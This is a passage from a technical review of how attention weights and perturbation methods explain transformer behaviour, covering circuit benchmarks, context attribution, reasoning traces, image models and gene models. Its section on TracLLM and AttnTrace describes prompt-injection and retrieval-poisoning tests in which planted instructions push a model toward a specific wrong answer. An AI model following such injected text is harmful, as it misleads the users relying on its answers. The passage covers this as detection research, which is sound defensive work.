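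CMD's design also favours patching methods, because the benchmark grades circuits by patching everything outside them with the same kind of counterfactual. Zhou and Shah's question about deletion tests applies again. To avoid this problem, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform the name task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They could then compute the AUROC over edges, which is the chance that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it.

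| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based method | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Here flow routes did much better than chance. A random ranking should average 0.5, so its score of 0.44 shows roughly how noisy the results are. The best gradient method's lead of 0.10 is not large compared with that noise.

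The result for exact edge patching is harder to understand, because the gradient methods exist to approximate it. Its AUROC of 0.28 is worse than chance, but the ranking is still informative, since reversing it would give 0.72. Many edges of the planted circuit may have negative effects when patched one at a time, which would put them last in a signed ranking. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to treat exact patching as ground truth by definition. It measures the effect of a particular intervention exactly, but that effect need not identify the edges that the designers put in the circuit.

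Later work on the benchmark has focused on gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats edge attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients, as MIB's best attribution methods. It replaces their gradient step with RelP and reports that this works well for edges in Llama 3.1.

### Elliptic curves and hidden causes

Two 2026 studies trained small transformers on problems where mathematics supplies part of the answer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) uses a problem from number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, which has finitely many solutions in fractions if the curve's rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. For each prime *p*, the number of solutions modulo *p* determines a number called the trace, $a_p$. The traces at composite positions follow from those at primes.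 For example, $a_{26} = a_2 \times a_{13}$.

Konda trained 50 two-layer models to predict a curve's rank from its first 128 traces, and they were about 99 percent accurate. The attention patterns were broadly sensible, since the classification token gave more weight to prime positions than to composite ones in 198 of the 200 first-layer heads. For one representative model, Konda then patched the vector at each position from a rank 0 curve into the run on a rank 1 curve and averaged the effects over 200 pairs. The table compares these effects with the attention weights of one first-layer head.

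| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The prime 31 has the largest effect but gets almost no attention, while 11 gets the most attention and has almost no effect. Konda concludes that attention shows that primes are important but not which ones, and presents this as an instance of Jain and Wallace's finding.

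Attention and patching disagree here, but this doesn't show that patching is right and attention wrong. The attention column covers one head, whereas patching a position changes what every head can read there, so position 31 may matter through another head. The patching effects are also small, at most 3.4 percent of the gap between the two curves, and have no measure of spread.

Another of Konda's results agrees with the attention weights instead. The neuron that best separates the two ranks has input weights that closely follow the Mestre-Nagao sum, with a rank correlation of 0.997. That formula multiplies each trace by a weight proportional to $\log p / p$, which is 0.22 for 11 and 0.11 for 31. The model receives rescaled traces, which narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, so by this standard 11 should matter more than 31. Patching effects also depend on how much the two curves differ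 at a position, so a prime with a large weight can have a small average effect. And because the traces are linked, patching position 13 but not position 26 produces a combination that no curve has.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, used a problem where the right answer is a probability. Their training sequences consist of triplets of symbols. Each triplet has a cause, which is plus or minus, and two effects that each match the cause with probability *p*, in random order. After seeing only the effects, an ideal predictor adds $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log odds of a plus cause for each plus effect and subtracts it for each minus effect. With *p* = 0.8, two plus effects make a plus cause 94 percent likely, while one plus and one minus leave it at 50 percent.

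Mohammadpour and Franke's models have two layers with one head each and only 4,051 parameters. Attention combines the symbols so that one coordinate of the residual stream tracks the evidence about the cause. The final layer normalisation turns this coordinate into an approximate probability. When they changed the internal representation, the predictions moved in a way consistent with Bayes' rule.

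An attention pattern can show that a head collects both effects. But if the head weights them equally, its pattern is the same whether they agree, when the right answer is 94 percent, or disagree, when it is 50 percent. The value vectors differ between the two cases, and part of the calculation happens in the normalisation, which heat maps don't show.

Mohammadpour and Franke also explain why attention looked better in some earlier studies, which reported that attention patterns recovered the causal structure of the training data. Each token in that data depended on the token a fixed number of places earlier, so a head that tracked position would match the true structure by design. Shuffling the order within each triplet removes this coincidence. The same precaution would help any benchmark with planted clues.

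### Using patterns to propose heads and patching to confirm them

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so an experimenter can patch each one exactly without a shortlist. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and patching each at 20 token positions takes 20,480 runs per prompt pair. Attention patterns can narrow down which heads to patch, and in models of any size they suggest what a head might be doing. The cases above support the following procedure.

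1. Choose the task, the counterfactual prompts and the output measure before looking at any patterns. Keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, or report the two groups separately.
2. Define the expected pattern as a number, such as the average weight from the last position to the correct name, and compute it for every head. Keep a generous share of the ranking. A cut at 2 percent would have missed most function-vector heads.
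3. Add the heads that attribution patching ranks highly, whatever their patterns look like. This gives a head with an unexpected pattern a chance to appear.
4. Patch each candidate's output and keep the sign of the effect. Then patch only the direct path to the logits, to separate heads that write the answer from heads that steer others.
5. Compare the effect with that of the same number of random heads in the same layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses this control for induction heads. It sets the chosen heads' contributions to zero after the softmax, so their attention weights stay the same.
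6. Test what the head takes from the highlighted position. Set that single attention weight to zero, and patch in counterfactuals that change one property at a time, such as the name or its position.
7. Ablate all the confirmed heads together. If the behaviour survives, repeat the search in the ablated model to find backup heads.
8. Use the explanation to predict an error on new prompts, and include a control.

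Wang and colleagues carried out the last step with the name task. If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

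## Tracing an answer to passages in a long prompt

Circuit studies explain short completions, often a single word, but people who use language models more often want to know where a whole answer came from. Many systems retrieve dozens of passages from a database, add them to the prompt and have the model answer from them. Context attribution is the task of finding which of these passages caused the answer.

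A passage that caused an answer doesn't have to support it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a passage and makes a false claim. A search for causes should find the misread passage, but a search for supporting evidence finds nothing. A passage may also support a claim that the model already learned in training, in which case removing the passage changes the answer little.

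### Planted passages and measured removals

Experimenters get a known answer in one of two ways. They can plant a passage that leads the model to a wrong answer and check whether a method finds it. Or they can remove passages from the prompt and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Two measures use removals:

- The top-*k* drop is comprehensiveness for a single *k*, applied to passages and to the answer's log probability.
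- The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores at once. The experimenter removes many random sets of passages, adds up the scores of the passages that remain each time, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer.

Like other deletion tests, both measures favour methods that learn from removals, so planted passages are a useful check on them.

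### ContextCite

ContextCite removes each sentence of the prompt with probability one half and records how likely the model now is to produce the original statement. It does this 32 times or more and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_s w_s v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is 1 if sentence *s* stayed in the prompt and 0 if it did not, $p(v)$ is the probability of the statement, and $w_s$ is the sentence's score. LASSO fits the scores and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means few removals are needed. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

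Random removal can find redundant passages that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.9 if at least one of two passages is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. Under random removal, the average of the left side of the formula is 2.2 when the first passage is present and 0 when it is absent, so a plain linear fit gives each passage a score of 2.2. This advantage shrinks as the number of redundant passages grows. With five passages that each suffice, the same calculation gives each a score of only 0.27, because removing a random half of the prompt rarely removes all four of the others. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues suspect that the linear formula may fail when many sentences contain the same information.

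With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient norm and text similarity on question answering and news summaries. Averaged attention, which sums each sentence's weights over all layers and heads, came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also beat attention rollout and gradient × input in further tests that added Mistral 7B.

ContextCite needs 32 extra runs per answer, though they can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer. It can also miss an indirect source. If an answer gives someone's birth year and then their age, the age follows from the year already written, so the method may find no source for it in the prompt.

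Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues inserted text that made Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise Wikipedia articles. For one article, ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the inserted text. Tests that use planted passages should therefore check that the passage causes the behaviour, as with planted clues in classifiers.

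### Learning a weight for each head

Averaged attention gives every head an equal say. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, scores a passage *s* by

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s), \qquad A_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

where *Y* is the set of positions in the answer, $A_h(s)$ is the weight that head *h* gives the passage, averaged over those positions, and $\theta_h$ is the learned coefficient of the head.

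Suppose one head attends to facts and another mostly to punctuation. The first passage gets 0.30 from the fact head and 0.02 from the other, while the second passage gets 0.05 and 0.50. Plain averaging ranks the second passage first, 0.275 to 0.16. Summing the scores with a coefficient of 1 for the fact head and 0.1 for the other ranks the first passage first, 0.302 to 0.10.

To fit AT2's coefficients, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry masked random sets of tokens 32 times in each of 2,000 training examples. They chose the coefficients whose summed scores correlated best with the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers at 32 removals each. Once the coefficients were fitted, AT2 attributed a new answer on Llama 3.1 8B in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time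 of one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights because fast attention code doesn't store them.

AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient on both removal measures. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style fit that used many removals for each answer, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The heads with large coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so a rule such as "use the last layer" would have failed on both.

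These results show that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removal, once training on removals has identified which heads to use. They are weaker evidence about attention without that training. AT2 also adds up the scores of separate tokens, so it can't represent cases where two passages matter only in combination. As Ding and colleagues noted for translation, the model computes the attention weights before it chooses the word.

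### Finding planted passages: TracLLM and AttnTrace

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with planted passages, and *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reused it to evaluate an attention-based method. In one half of the test, the researchers insert an instruction into a document of more than 10,000 words at five random places, then split the document into 100-word passages. The instruction tells the model to give a specific wrong answer. In the other half, they add five false texts to a database, and the system retrieves 50 passages for each question. Each method selects five passages, and its precision is the share of these that were planted.

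TracLLM works by perturbation alone. For a prompt of 200 passages, it would start with eight groups of 25, score each group, keep the best five and split them in half. After about six rounds, five single passages remain. It can score a group in several ways and keeps the highest result, because each way fails on some prompts:

- Leave-one-out misses redundant passages, such as an injected instruction and an honest article that give the same release date for a television series.
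- Running the model on one passage alone fails when the answer combines two. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" answer a question about Alice and Charlie only together.
- Shapley values average a group's effect over many random orders of adding the groups. This handles both cases but needs many runs. TracLLM averages only the largest fifth or so of the effects, since a group often adds nothing until its partner is present.

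AttnTrace modifies averaged attention in two ways. It scores each passage by the average weight of its five highest-weighted tokens, because much of a passage's attention falls on a few tokens such as full stops. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the sentence at these tokens. AttnTrace also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each with 40 percent of the passages, and averages the results.

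The subsets are meant to counter dispersion, the splitting of attention among several passages that say the same thing. Dispersion can't change which passage ranks first within one head, because softmax lowers all the weights by the same factor, but it can change the ranking once weights are averaged over heads. Suppose a planted passage has nine times the unnormalized weight of the rest of the prompt on one head, so its attention weight is 0.9, while a second head always gives 0.3 to an irrelevant passage. With one planted copy, the averages are 0.45 for the planted passage and 0.15 for the irrelevant one. With five copies, the first head gives each copy 9/46 = 0.20, so each averages 0.10 and the irrelevant passage ranks first. In a subset that contains two of the copies, each would average 0.24 and again rank above the irrelevant passage.

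The table gives precision and seconds per answer for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset from each half of the test.

| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | False texts (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
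| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Plain averaged attention did about as well as ContextCite here and took about two seconds instead of several minutes. The time comparison is unfair to ContextCite, though, because Wang, Zou and colleagues raised its removals from the usual 64 to 500 to match TracLLM's computation. With 64 removals, it would take roughly 50 seconds on the first dataset. The five copies also make the test very hard for leave-one-out, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would do with a single planted passage.

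A simple perturbation, running the model on each passage alone, nearly matched AttnTrace, the best attention score, on all three datasets with injected instructions (0.94 to 0.98 against 0.96 to 0.99) and was five to eight times as fast. AttnTrace had a clear lead only on the false texts. When two planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace again did at least as well as TracLLM. Both found 98 percent of the injected instructions, and AttnTrace found 99 percent of the false texts against TracLLM's 91 percent.

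AT2 beat averaged attention on all three datasets with injected instructions but did worse on all three with false texts. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that coefficients trained on general instructions work on other question-answering data, but attacks may differ too much from the training examples for this to hold. Coefficients learned from removals on one kind of prompt need to be checked again before use on another.

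Finding a planted passage is limited evidence that a method explains a model's computation, as the test on closed models shows. Nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-5's attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues gave its answers to Llama 3.1 8B and used Llama's attention. Precision on injected instructions was 0.68, almost the same as for Llama's own answers (0.69), and removing the five passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60 percent to zero. AttnTrace had evidently found the cause, but Llama's weights can't describe how GPT-5 used it. A reader could also match the wrong answer to the planted text by comparing them. *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents shortcuts for leave-one-out, reports more generally that smaller stand-in models give attributions less faithful to those of the target model.

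### Retrieval heads

In these tests the planted text contains the wrong answer almost word for word, so a head that copies from the prompt would attend directly to that text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies such heads, which attend to the relevant earlier tokens while the model repeats their content. The researchers selected the heads by their attention, then tested them by masking.

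The test hides one short sentence in a long text and asks about it. In the paper's example, the correct answer is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With the retrieval heads masked, the model recommends going to the beach, which is fluent but made up. Masking randomly selected other heads doesn't affect the answer. The retrieval heads therefore matter for finding the fact but hardly at all for writing a grammatical sentence.

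*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) provides further evidence that retrieval heads matter. It masks these heads to create a contrast for training, which improved performance on long prompts in four models from three families. Attention patterns identified important heads better here than in Yin and Steinhardt's study, where heads chosen by an induction pattern mattered little for learning a task from examples. The likely reason is that the pattern matches the task, since a head that copies a fact has to attend to where the fact is.

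### Sentences that steer a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of the prompt for everything that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the most important sentences in this text. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and 20 reasoning traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems, with an average length of 144 sentences.

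Their reference score is resampling, which avoids deleting anything. To test a sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model writes a replacement sentence of its own, and they keep only the runs where the replacement has a clearly different meaning. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

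$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer in runs that contain sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer in runs where $T_i$ replaced it. The model generated all the text, so the inputs are natural.

The attention score comes from 16 attention heads called receiver heads. These are the heads with the highest kurtosis in the average weight each sentence gets from sentences at least four places later. Kurtosis is high when a few sentences get far more attention than the rest. Receiver heads tend to agree on which sentences stand out (an average correlation of 0.60), but randomly chosen heads agree almost as much (0.45). Ablating receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy more than ablating random heads did.

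| Comparison with resampling | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 |
| Blocking all attention to a sentence | 0.20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The first row compares one score per sentence, and the other two compare the effects of one sentence on another. Even so, the table gives a reason not to blame attention for the low correlation between receiver heads and resampling, because blocking attention is also a perturbation and agrees with resampling no better. Blocking attention tests mostly direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial given the noise in 100 samples, but the correlations are still too low to identify the important sentences in any single piece of reasoning.

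Resampling and receiver-head attention agree better when scores are averaged by sentence type. Both give high scores to planning sentences and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back, and low scores to calculations. But in a third test, where Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations changed the answer most. Resampling gives little credit to a calculation that follows from an earlier plan because the model will usually produce it again, even though the answer depends on it.

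Attention did as well as perturbation on passages when the answer repeated words from the prompt, when the score picked out the several heads or token positions that carried the signal, and when the test measured only where the text came from. None of these conditions fits a plan well. A plan can determine the next twenty sentences without any of them copying it. Part of its influence also passes through the sentences in between, and attention from later positions attributes that part to those sentences instead of the plan.

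Some researchers already use the attention score on its own. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies ways to stop others from training copies on a model's reasoning, uses receiver-head attention to select the important sentences in the output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Bogdan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 in the model where they checked this score, so the selection needs its own resampling test.

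## Image models and biological models

Explanations of image and gene models can be checked against known answers. People can outline the object in a picture, and researchers can switch off a gene and see what changes in the cell. Because these answers are obtained independently of the model, they don't directly show what information it used.

### Two tests for image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-Base, used in many early tests, has patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patch tokens plus a classification token. To make a heat map, the experimenter takes the classification token's row of scores, arranges the 196 patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

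The outline test treats the heat map as a guess at where the object is. The experimenter marks every pixel that scores above the map's average and compares the marked area with an outline that people drew. Suppose the object covers 50 of the 196 patches, and the map marks 40 patches, 30 of them on the object. The intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, is 30/60 = 0.5. Pixel accuracy is 166/196, or 85 percent. But a map that marked nothing would still score 146/196, or 74 percent, so pixel accuracy is generous when objects are small.

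The deletion test works as it does for text, except that the experimenter masks pixels and records the model's accuracy, often running the test once from the highest-scoring pixels down and once from the lowest-scoring up.

### Early results on ViT-Base

Chefer, Gur and Wolf ran both tests in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), using 50,000 ImageNet photographs for deletion and 4,276 outlined images for overlap. Their method multiplied relevance scores from a form of LRP by gradients and combined the layers as rollout does. Their next paper replaced the relevance scores with plain attention weights and repeated the deletion test. The numbers are areas under the accuracy curve and overlaps, all in percent.

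| Score | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Gap | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 40.82 |
| LRP through all layers | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 32.89 |
| LRP, last layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 57.94 |
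| Relevance × gradient | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 61.95 |
| Attention × gradient | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 | – |

(Grad-CAM is an older method for image models that weights a layer's activations by their gradients. Here it uses the classification token's attention weights.)

Attention times gradient did as well as relevance times gradient, and Chefer and colleagues concluded that the relevance step was unnecessary. Rollout clearly beat raw weights, but combining layers added only a little to the best methods' scores. Relevance times gradient reached an overlap of 59.93 from the last layer alone, compared with 61.95 for all layers and 46.37 for raw weights.

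The comparison has no random baseline and leaves out perturbation methods, because running them on this many images would have taken too much computation. The averages also don't show that raw weights and rollout give the same heat map for a photograph containing both a zebra and an elephant, whichever animal the experimenter asks about.

Rollout's good result did not extend to a different kind of image model. Chefer and colleagues also tested DETR, an encoder-decoder model that draws boxes around objects. They turned each heat map into an outline and scored the outlines by average precision on 5,000 images, lowering the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2. Attention times gradient scored 13.1, raw weights 5.6 and rollout 0.1.

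### What has changed since

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested rollout and related methods on newer image classifiers and found them uncompetitive in their original form. They blame the multiplication across layers, which can shrink the scores almost to zero. ALTI, which sets some scores to zero in every layer, produced nearly blank maps and did worse than random on one ViT-Base model, but it was competitive on the larger EVA Large. Attention times gradient, previously the leading method, fell behind Grad-CAM in an example on EVA Large.

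Their remedy is to add instead of multiplying. They apply an attribution method *A* to the part of the model that starts at layer *l*, repeat this for every starting layer in the second half of the model, and sum the maps:

$$\text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=\lceil L/2 \rceil}^{L-1} A(f_l)(x_l)$$

Here $f_l$ is the model from layer *l* onwards and $x_l$ is the input to that layer. Skipping the first half of the layers removes those that produced the noisiest maps. The summation improved several methods, including gradient × input, and usually did little harm to the others.

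Mehri and colleagues also changed the deletion test. They removed patches from the input entirely, keeping the positions of the remaining patches, whereas earlier tests had painted over the deleted ones. Random importance scores then did surprisingly well on the insertion test, which adds patches in order of importance, because the models recognise objects from a random scattering of patches. A high insertion score is therefore weak evidence for an attribution method unless the study also reports the insertion score for random importance scores.

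*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) applies activation patching to the same problem. Its method, CAAP, is a form of denoising that runs the model on the photograph and on a blank white image. For each patch, it copies the activations of that patch and its eight neighbours from the photograph into the blank run, in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and records the class score. Giving each patch its own classification token lets CAAP score all patches in two forward passes.

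They compared CAAP with ten other methods on four large vision transformers. In each cell below, the first number is the insertion area minus the deletion area, and the second is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. Higher is better for both.

| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −11.6 / 15 | 4.8 / 33 | 10.9 / 34 | −5.5 / 3 |
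| Relevance × gradient | 14.8 / 20 | 22.2 / 41 | 10.6 / 37 | 29.1 / 34 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 / 50 | 26.5 / 56 | 26.7 / 44 | 30.4 / 70 |
| Libra IxG+ (gradient × input with a corrected backward pass) | 19.2 / 51 | 31.0 / 37 | 14.2 / 36 | 35.8 / 39 |
| CAAP | 30.8 / 73 | 41.5 / 74 | 37.0 / 41 | 33.3 / 83 |

Rollout performed far better than Grad-CAM on ViT-Base in 2020 but performs worse on all four models here. The models here are larger, the tests differ, and the two studies may have applied Grad-CAM to different layers, so no single cause explains the reversal. The older ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to current image models.

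CAAP usually did best, but on the gap between insertion and deletion scores, Libra IxG+ beat it for DeiT3, and a method that masks random regions of the input beat it on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. The pointing scores have errors of about 4 points, which would be consistent with a sample of only about 130 images. Two of CAAP's inventors also worked on SkipPLUS, so a test by another group would be useful.

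Izadi and colleagues concede that a few real patches inside a blank image are unlike the activations the model normally produces. CAAP also scores positions, and by the middle layers a position holds information from other parts of the image. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example in a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained objects A and B, and the other only A. Copying A's middle-layer activations from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the model's answer from 2 to 1, so the activations at A's position evidently carried information about the count, although A was present in both images. In the final layer, a simple classifier could still read a lot of information from the object's tokens, but patching them did not change the answer.

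### Why an outline is not proof

Suppose a classifier recognises speedboats by the white wake behind them. A faithful heat map would highlight the water and match the boat's outline poorly, while a program that traces objects would match it well without any access to the classifier. *CIGMA*, a 2026 method for scoring the attention heads of vision transformers, starts from the observation that these models often rely on the background. Agreement with an outline therefore measures plausibility, as agreement with human annotators does.

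On DeiT3, the two tests ranked Libra IxG+ and Grad-CAM differently. Libra IxG+ had the widest gap between insertion and deletion of all the methods, but its highest-scoring pixel was inside the object in only 39 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for Grad-CAM, which had a narrower gap. Mehri and colleagues accept that overlap lacks a strong theoretical justification and use it as a sanity check, though they found that methods that did well on deletion tended to do well on overlap too.

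An experimenter can make the object's outline more informative by pasting the object onto a new background and keeping only the images where the model's prediction stays the same. Swapping "key" for "keys" in a grammar test is the same precaution.

### Switching off genes and enhancers

An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from tens of thousands of letters away. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) blocks a chosen gene or enhancer without cutting the DNA, so biologists can measure which genes become more or less active. If blocking an enhancer lowers a gene's activity, the enhancer affects that gene, regardless of what any model computes.

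Unlike erasure, which intervenes on the model, CRISPRi intervenes on the cell. If an attribution method misses an enhancer that CRISPRi has confirmed, the method may have failed, or the model may never have learned the enhancer's connection to its gene.

In 2021, Avsec and colleagues compared attention weights, gradient × input and simulated mutation as ways to score enhancers in Enformer, a model that reads about 200,000 letters of DNA and predicts gene activity in many types of cell. Simulated mutation changes the letters of a candidate enhancer and measures how much the prediction changes. It is a form of erasure, with the advantage that the altered input is still a DNA sequence. Enformer's scores were about as good at identifying CRISPRi-confirmed enhancers as a leading method that needs laboratory measurements from the cells as input.

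Attention is at a disadvantage in this comparison because Enformer's attention layers are shared across all its outputs and give the same weights for every cell type. An experimenter can compute gradient and mutation scores for the cell type in the experiment, and scores specific to the right cell type did better than scores that were not.

### Attention in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells, with genes as tokens. Their developers promoted attention weights as a way to find which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this against public CRISPRi data. For each silenced gene, he ranked the other genes by their attention weights and computed the AUROC, the chance that a gene whose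 activity changed outranks one whose activity did not. He compared this with ranking the genes by how strongly their activity correlates with the silenced gene's, and by properties of their own, such as how much their activity varies between cells.

| Score for Geneformer's largest version | Leukaemia cells (K562) | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
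| Variance of the second gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three properties of the second gene combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the biologists silence, so it doesn't show which genes regulate which. It still predicts responses well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Attention outperformed correlation in retinal cells, but Kendiukhov attributes this to attention being a better proxy for such general properties. When he compared only genes with similar activity, variance and detection rate, attention's AUROC fell to 0.609 in leukaemia cells and 0.568 in retinal cells.

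Attention did match some known biology. It agreed best with a database of interacting proteins in early layers and with TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets, in late layers. It is unclear how much of the TRRUST match is a side effect of gene activity. In one of the paper's analyses, correcting for activity removes about 76 percent of attention's advantage over chance, while in another 97 percent of the advantage survives. The two analyses probably correct for different things.

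The result depends on the measure here too. Giving scGPT more cells made the top of its attention ranking match TRRUST less well in all nine runs, but the AUROC of the whole ranking rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

### Were the regulatory heads dispensable?

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well each one recovered TRRUST and then switched some of them off.

| Heads switched off | AUROC for CRISPRi outcomes |
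|---|---|
| none | 0.704 |
| 5 best matches to TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 20 best matches | 0.703 |
| 50 best matches | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 5 worst matches | 0.706 |

He concludes that the heads best matched to known regulation matter less than random ones. The differences are tiny, although the drop from removing random heads was statistically significant. Removing the five worst-matched heads improved the result, so the best-matched heads were not the most dispensable.

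This test also seems to measure the quality of the attention ranking, not the quality of the model's own predictions. The starting value of 0.704 equals the score of the attention weights in layer 13, and the paper's summary lists the ablation as a test of attention scores. If the score comes from layer 13, switching off anything later in the network cannot change it. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 gave exactly the starting value. Many of the best matches to TRRUST are also in late layers, so the same problem may affect them.

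In another of Kendiukhov's checks, however, switching off the best-matched heads changed Geneformer's output logits 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. He reports this to show that the intervention worked, but it is also evidence that the model uses these heads for something.

The results on these models come from one author, Kendiukhov. In a companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), he broke the internal vectors of both models into simpler features. Between 29 and 59 percent of these features matched known biology, but only 6.2 percent of the regulators he tested produced a specific response in the features when biologists silenced them. Other groups produced the laboratory data, but he chose the layers, scores and controls in both papers. He acknowledges that he has no positive control,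 meaning a realistic case in which the procedure recovers well-established regulation. He also found a robust attention signal for 7 of 18 individual regulators, so the failure is not uniform.

Independent work supports part of this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) compared five such foundation models with simple linear baselines at predicting the effects of altering a gene, and none of the models did better. They did not examine attention. If the models never learned which genes regulate which others, attention that faithfully explained the models would also fail to recover regulation, so the CRISPRi comparison could not count against attention as an explanation of the model.

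## Why results differ between models and tasks

An attention-based score can miss a known answer because the model never learned it, as may have happened with the gene models. But attention also misses evidence that models do use, more often in some models than in others. Averaged attention traced answers to passages well in Llama 3 8B and poorly in Phi-3-mini. In the MIB benchmark, the error of information flow routes was twice as large on Llama 3.1 8B as on GPT-2 small. Five properties of transformers can produce such differences, and an experimenter can test for each.

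### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when the head uses nothing from the text. In trained models, the weight then usually goes to a sink, a token that gets a large weight regardless of its relevance. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads.

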